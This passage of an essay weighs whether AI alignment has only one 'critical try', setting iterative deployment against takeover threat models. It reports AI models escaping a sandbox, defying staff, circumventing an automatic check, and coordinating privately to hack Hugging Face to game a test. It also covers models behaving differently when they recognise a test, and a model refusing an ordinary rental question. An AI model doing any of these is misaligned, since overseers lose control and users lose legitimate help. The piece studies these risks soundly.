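OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* appeared in February 2023, three months after the company released ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that it had to keep deploying weaker versions of the technology and learning from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It expected the first AGI to be one point on a continuum, and thought a gradual transition would give governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low.

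OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of AI progress. In the first, AI jumps from solving toy problems to transforming the world, and people can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. In the second, AI advances step by step, and the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second.

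OpenAI's example of the first view was GPT-2, a language model it held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, disputed this, arguing that the release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI published the model in four sizes between February and November 2019, looking for signs of misuse along the way. If Brundage is right, a developer can be very cautious and still learn from release.

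In its 2025 retrospective, *Ten years*, OpenAI called iterative deployment one of its best decisions and said it had become the industry standard. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release its models anyway, so its verdict is weak evidence. Its caveats are more informative. The retrospective described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if deployment came to do more harm than good, and warned that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly.

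Those qualifications leave much of the MIRI writers' argument intact. Fermi's team added material to the pile steadily, and the pile still had a threshold. Small steps between models give developers more chances to notice a threshold coming, but they don't rule one out.

### Four kinds of critical try

Joe Carlsmith begins *On first critical tries in AI alignment* with an example that makes the phrase less alarming. Drinking from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, because someone who drank a deadly poison would never learn from the mistake. Nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. A try should worry people only if failure is both final and reasonably probable.

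He then tied the phrase to the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, a position he called a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because AI can't take over, but afterwards their safety depends on AI not choosing to. AI systems could reach this position in several ways, and he thought some were easier to avoid than others.

| Who has the advantage | What would have to go wrong | How people might avoid it |
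|---|---|---|
| One system | It tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems that can coordinate | They all join an attempt | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and stop the systems from coordinating |
| Many systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Very hard to avoid, since it needs no coordination |
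| Many systems acting separately over a long time | They all seek power, one after another | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thought people should try to prevent any single AI system from ever getting this advantage. They could spread power widely and improve defences as fast as AI improves. He was less hopeful about preventing groups of systems from getting it. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and people might need further AI systems to watch the defender. These systems could then take over if they acted together. He suggested denying them any private way to communicate and giving some of the guarding to simpler tools that don't pursue goals.

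Timing matters most when systems act separately. Suppose one AI escapes from a company and starts gathering resources in one country, and later another does the same elsewhere. People are more likely to have dealt with the first before the second begins if the escapes are six months apart than if they are a few days apart. A war could lead several systems to try this at once, and so could seeing another system succeed.

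This weakens the idea that everything must depend on a single launch. With several systems, more has to go wrong before people lose control. But that helps much less if the systems share a flaw. Models that developers train in similar ways may well share one, like the student programs that failed on the same cases.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that several superintelligences would make a deal that suited all of them, and would have no reason to spare people. He adds that even a good plan for making them police each other would get only one try, because nobody would be left to attempt another if the whole plan failed.

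### One war, many battles

Yudkowsky's main answer to people who point to the many models that will come before superintelligence is an analogy to the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders drew on their experience of the First World War. They left the forested Ardennes lightly defended because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move up troops. In May 1940, German forces got through faster than that, and France signed an armistice about six weeks after the attack began.

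Yudkowsky considers it a mistake to conclude that failure of a large project is tolerable because failure in some small parts of it is. He points out that French soldiers could lose a battle without losing the war, but France had only one try at the war as a whole. Similarly, a founder can redesign a shoe many times but usually gets one chance to make the shoe company succeed.

But Germany also had only one try, as a reader noted in the comments on the essay, and its plan worked. So having a single try doesn't by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he also believes that developers understand AI far less well than generals understand war or NASA understands space.

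Another reader asked whether every threat of extinction would count as a single try. Someone replied that an asteroid on its way to Earth poses a deadline rather than a single try, because if people have time to send one mission, see it fail and send a second, they have two tries. The same person defined a critical try as one where the attempt itself is likely to prevent another, such as running a superintelligence that could stop anyone from building a different one.

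Developers have had many attempts so far because no language model has been able to prevent its makers from building the next one. The remaining disagreement is over how much those attempts can teach developers about the first model able to stop them.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He also agreed that nobody has ensured that the problem is solvable, whereas scientists usually choose problems that seem just within reach. But he accused Yudkowsky of confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. In a comment on the post, Sam Marks added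 that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to study the problem.

Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. One of his defenders compared the critics to a gallery owner who, when asked whether the gallery will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, answers that selling paintings brings in money. The defender's point was that developers may learn from releasing models and still not learn enough in time.

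A commenter who was puzzled by the accusation of misrepresentation agreed that the dispute is about quantity, and pointed out that the essay offers no way to estimate it. The commenter also saw reason for hope whether a kind of misalignment appears early or late. If it appears early, in systems too weak to do much harm, developers can study it there, though what they learn may not apply later. If it appears late, developers will have had well-behaved systems for longer and can use them to do much of the safety work.

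This is one of the better arguments for iterative deployment, but its second half holds only if developers can tell which systems are well behaved and can check the safety work those systems produce. The commenter also acknowledged that handing safety research over to AI might itself be the first critical try.

The length of the period before superintelligence also matters. In comments on *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's case, readers argued over whether the case depended on a very fast takeoff. A defender asked whether three years of working with nearly human-level AGI would change the conclusion, since research in that time might be too rushed to save anyone. Specialists took 11 years to find the flaw in SIKE's underlying method, so three years could easily be too few. But developers in those three years would have nearly human-level systems to study, which MIRI's researchers didn't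 have when they worked on the off switch.

In *Book Review*, his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post on the MIRI book, Scott Alexander described a moderate position. Its supporters would keep AI companies honest and open, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and study how AI systems form goals. They would decide what to do next once dangerous AI was close enough for people to see the threat clearly. According to Alexander, MIRI sees this plan as like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid. The last step may be the plan's weakest. Carlsmith, who is much less pessimistic than MIRI, warned that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

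### Tests that models recognise

Testing can warn of that moment only if models behave in tests as they would elsewhere. In a related experiment reported in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason through a short set of principles against such behaviour before acting.

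Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the situations it covered, the training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is direct evidence that a lesson from one setting can carry over to others, which iterative deployment depends on.

But the models often wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. When the researchers changed that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they treated the situation as a test and more often if they treated it as real. The researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Neither model could have taken over anything, so the experiment also can't show what a model with that ability would do.

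Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model would do serious harm once it could get away with it. Let q be the chance that their tests would expose such a model, and suppose that a sound model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.1(1 − q) / (0.1(1 − q) + 0.9)

| Chance that the tests expose a dangerous model (q) | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
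|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

The better a model is at recognising tests, the lower q will be. Developers can estimate q for present models by training some to misbehave and seeing whether the tests catch them. The MIRI writers expect q to fall as models become more capable. If so, developers would learn less from the same clean result with each new model. An optimist could reply that developers can also make tests more realistic and look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test.

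Tests do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. The company held back a major product because of a fault it found before the public could use it, which is how testing before use should work.

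The case is less useful for judging a model that hides its faults, since testers could see GPT-6.1 Astra overstep its limits. OpenAI had also already built and run the model. If a model could cause irreversible harm, a decision not to release it could come too late, because Yudkowsky's critical try can happen during a test.

### Withdrawing a model and restoring it

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model with faults that tests had missed. The company had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

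Earlier models usually stopped and asked for help when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat system. It was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of the closed environment where it was supposed to work, then followed the contest's instructions instead of the staff's.

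In another case, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked it, it found a way around the check and said so, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions wasn't enough, since each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result of the whole sequence.

The company withdrew access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model tended to forget instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can pause it until the user has looked at what it is doing.

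OpenAI checked the repairs by rerunning a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, much as JPL engineers had reproduced Pathfinder's fault on a copy of its computer. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious attempt to get round the new safeguards in several weeks of use.

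This is good evidence that developers can repair a language model after they start using it, and that real use exposes faults that tests miss. But repairing the model can't undo a leak. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, other people in the contest had already seen it. A series of record-breaking entries built on the idea, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which found the post while another company was testing the model. This leak helped other researchers, but dangerous information would have spread the same way.

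OpenAI's rerun was also an imperfect test, because a model may not repeat the same behaviour and the company couldn't recreate each situation exactly. The model didn't hide what it was doing, and a monitor that reads a model's actions and reasoning works best on such a model. Developers can therefore learn less from the result about a model that has learned to conceal its aims.

AI may be able to do some of this repair work itself. In August 2026, Anthropic described a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Kraus hoped each generation of AI could give the next this sort of help, which would let repairs speed up along with AI development. But people can't measure whether a fix has worked until they know about the failure, so the study is less reassuring about unnoticed failures, the kind that most worries the MIRI writers.

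### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, according to its later technical report, it found that a large group of its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July.

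The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. An independent investigation by METR, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

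The MIRI writers had warned about much of this. The harm happened during a test and reached a company that had no part in it. The developer was slow to notice. The agents also had a private way to coordinate, which Carlsmith had hoped to deny them. Capable systems had found that a narrow goal, doing well on a test, was easier to reach with someone else's resources.

On the other side of the argument, people survived this failure and could study it. The agents left thousands of messages that investigators could read, so researchers now know far more about how large groups of agents cooperate than they did in June. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. METR's account of the motive doesn't suggest that the agents wanted power for its own sake or were waiting for a better opportunity.

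Neither reading settles what a stronger system would do. An attack meant to win a test is very different from an attempt to take over, and 700 agents cooperating openly on a board are much easier to investigate than a few that leave no record. But the agents didn't need to be hostile to people to do damage, which is the point Soares had made with his broom example.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems may never do anything unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. They expect people to get used to each escape attempt, so a slightly more competent one won't be news. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. In their view, an alarm raised too early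 makes people less likely to listen to later ones.

The response to the Hugging Face incident was stronger than this suggests. Outside investigators published their findings within about six weeks, and OpenAI delayed work it considered commercially important. But OpenAI resumed its largest run two days after METR's report appeared, so even a warning that got this much attention slowed the company only briefly.

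### When people can't check the work

Geoffrey Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, served as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and recently co-founded a research organisation called Resolution. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, recorded on 29 June 2026, less than two weeks before the break-in, he predicted a "phase shift" as AI passes human ability. If he is right, lessons from present models may not carry over, whether or not a model ever tries to deceive anyone.

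The podcast's summary, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, puts the threshold at the point where people can no longer reliably judge and correct a model's work. Beyond that point, models increasingly determine the feedback that shapes their successors. Irving pointed out that all the evidence AI companies have comes from below the threshold.

The companies know this, and he thought their plans were broadly alike. They train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise stronger ones, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He said this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He had disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, when they both worked at OpenAI. Amodei's idea, which they sketched on a blackboard around 2018 or 2019, was that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving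 well as developers made it larger.

Irving's doubts come partly from experience. Around 2022, he worked at DeepMind on a chatbot called Sparrow, which the team had trained to answer factual questions without being racist. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions without racism, but this good behaviour didn't carry over to poetry, and it readily wrote very racist poems.

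The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that more capable ones would surely make the connection. Irving answered that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had recently refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. This is a real failure to generalise, but a mild one, because the refusal was a nuisance and alignment is concerned with whether a strong model's failures would be harmful. Irving accepted that models may generalise better as they improve, but said people shouldn't count on it as much as they do.

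The shift might also come one area at a time. Models can already do some things better than almost anyone, and people could learn to supervise superhuman work in one area before facing it in all of them. They would learn least from areas such as chess or formal mathematics, where people can check a result without understanding how the machine reached it. Supervision is harder for judgements with no clear right answer, such as whether a research plan is wise.

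Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, has argued that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, which is too little time for a model to benefit from taking over the world, so models won't learn to attempt it. Irving called this completely wrong. A plan that takes years can consist of a written outline and many smaller jobs that each take less than a week, so a model that had learned to do week-long jobs and correct its own mistakes might be able to carry out the whole plan. This shows that short training tasks needn't limit what a model can do, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model would learn such a goal in the first place, which was also part of Shah's argument.

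According to the episode summary, Irving also noted that if an attempt to make a model more capable produces a weak one, its developers notice and try again. But if an attempt to align a very capable model fails badly enough, they may not get another chance. Companies have succeeded through trial and error, and he worried that they would also rely on it for alignment, where it could fail them. He wanted AI development to slow down immediately.

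He still saw three ways to learn about superintelligence before it exists: study the strongest present models, as the companies do; write a mathematical model of how it might behave; or design a small experiment that reproduces one of the difficulties he expects later. His example of the last came from work his colleague Beth Barnes did at OpenAI with people instead of machines.

Barnes was testing a proposal for supervising very capable AI, in which two systems debate a question and a person who couldn't have answered it alone judges who is right. In her version, two people argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who hadn't seen it. The hope was that the honest side would win by pointing out the other's mistakes. She found several ways for the dishonest side to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, but then found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater could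 present an argument so long and complicated that neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest one could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe it.

Irving said the arguments of today's models fail after a few exchanges, so these models would be poor subjects for this experiment. Barnes exposed the problem years before any model could exploit it, at no risk to anyone, and researchers still don't have a good solution.
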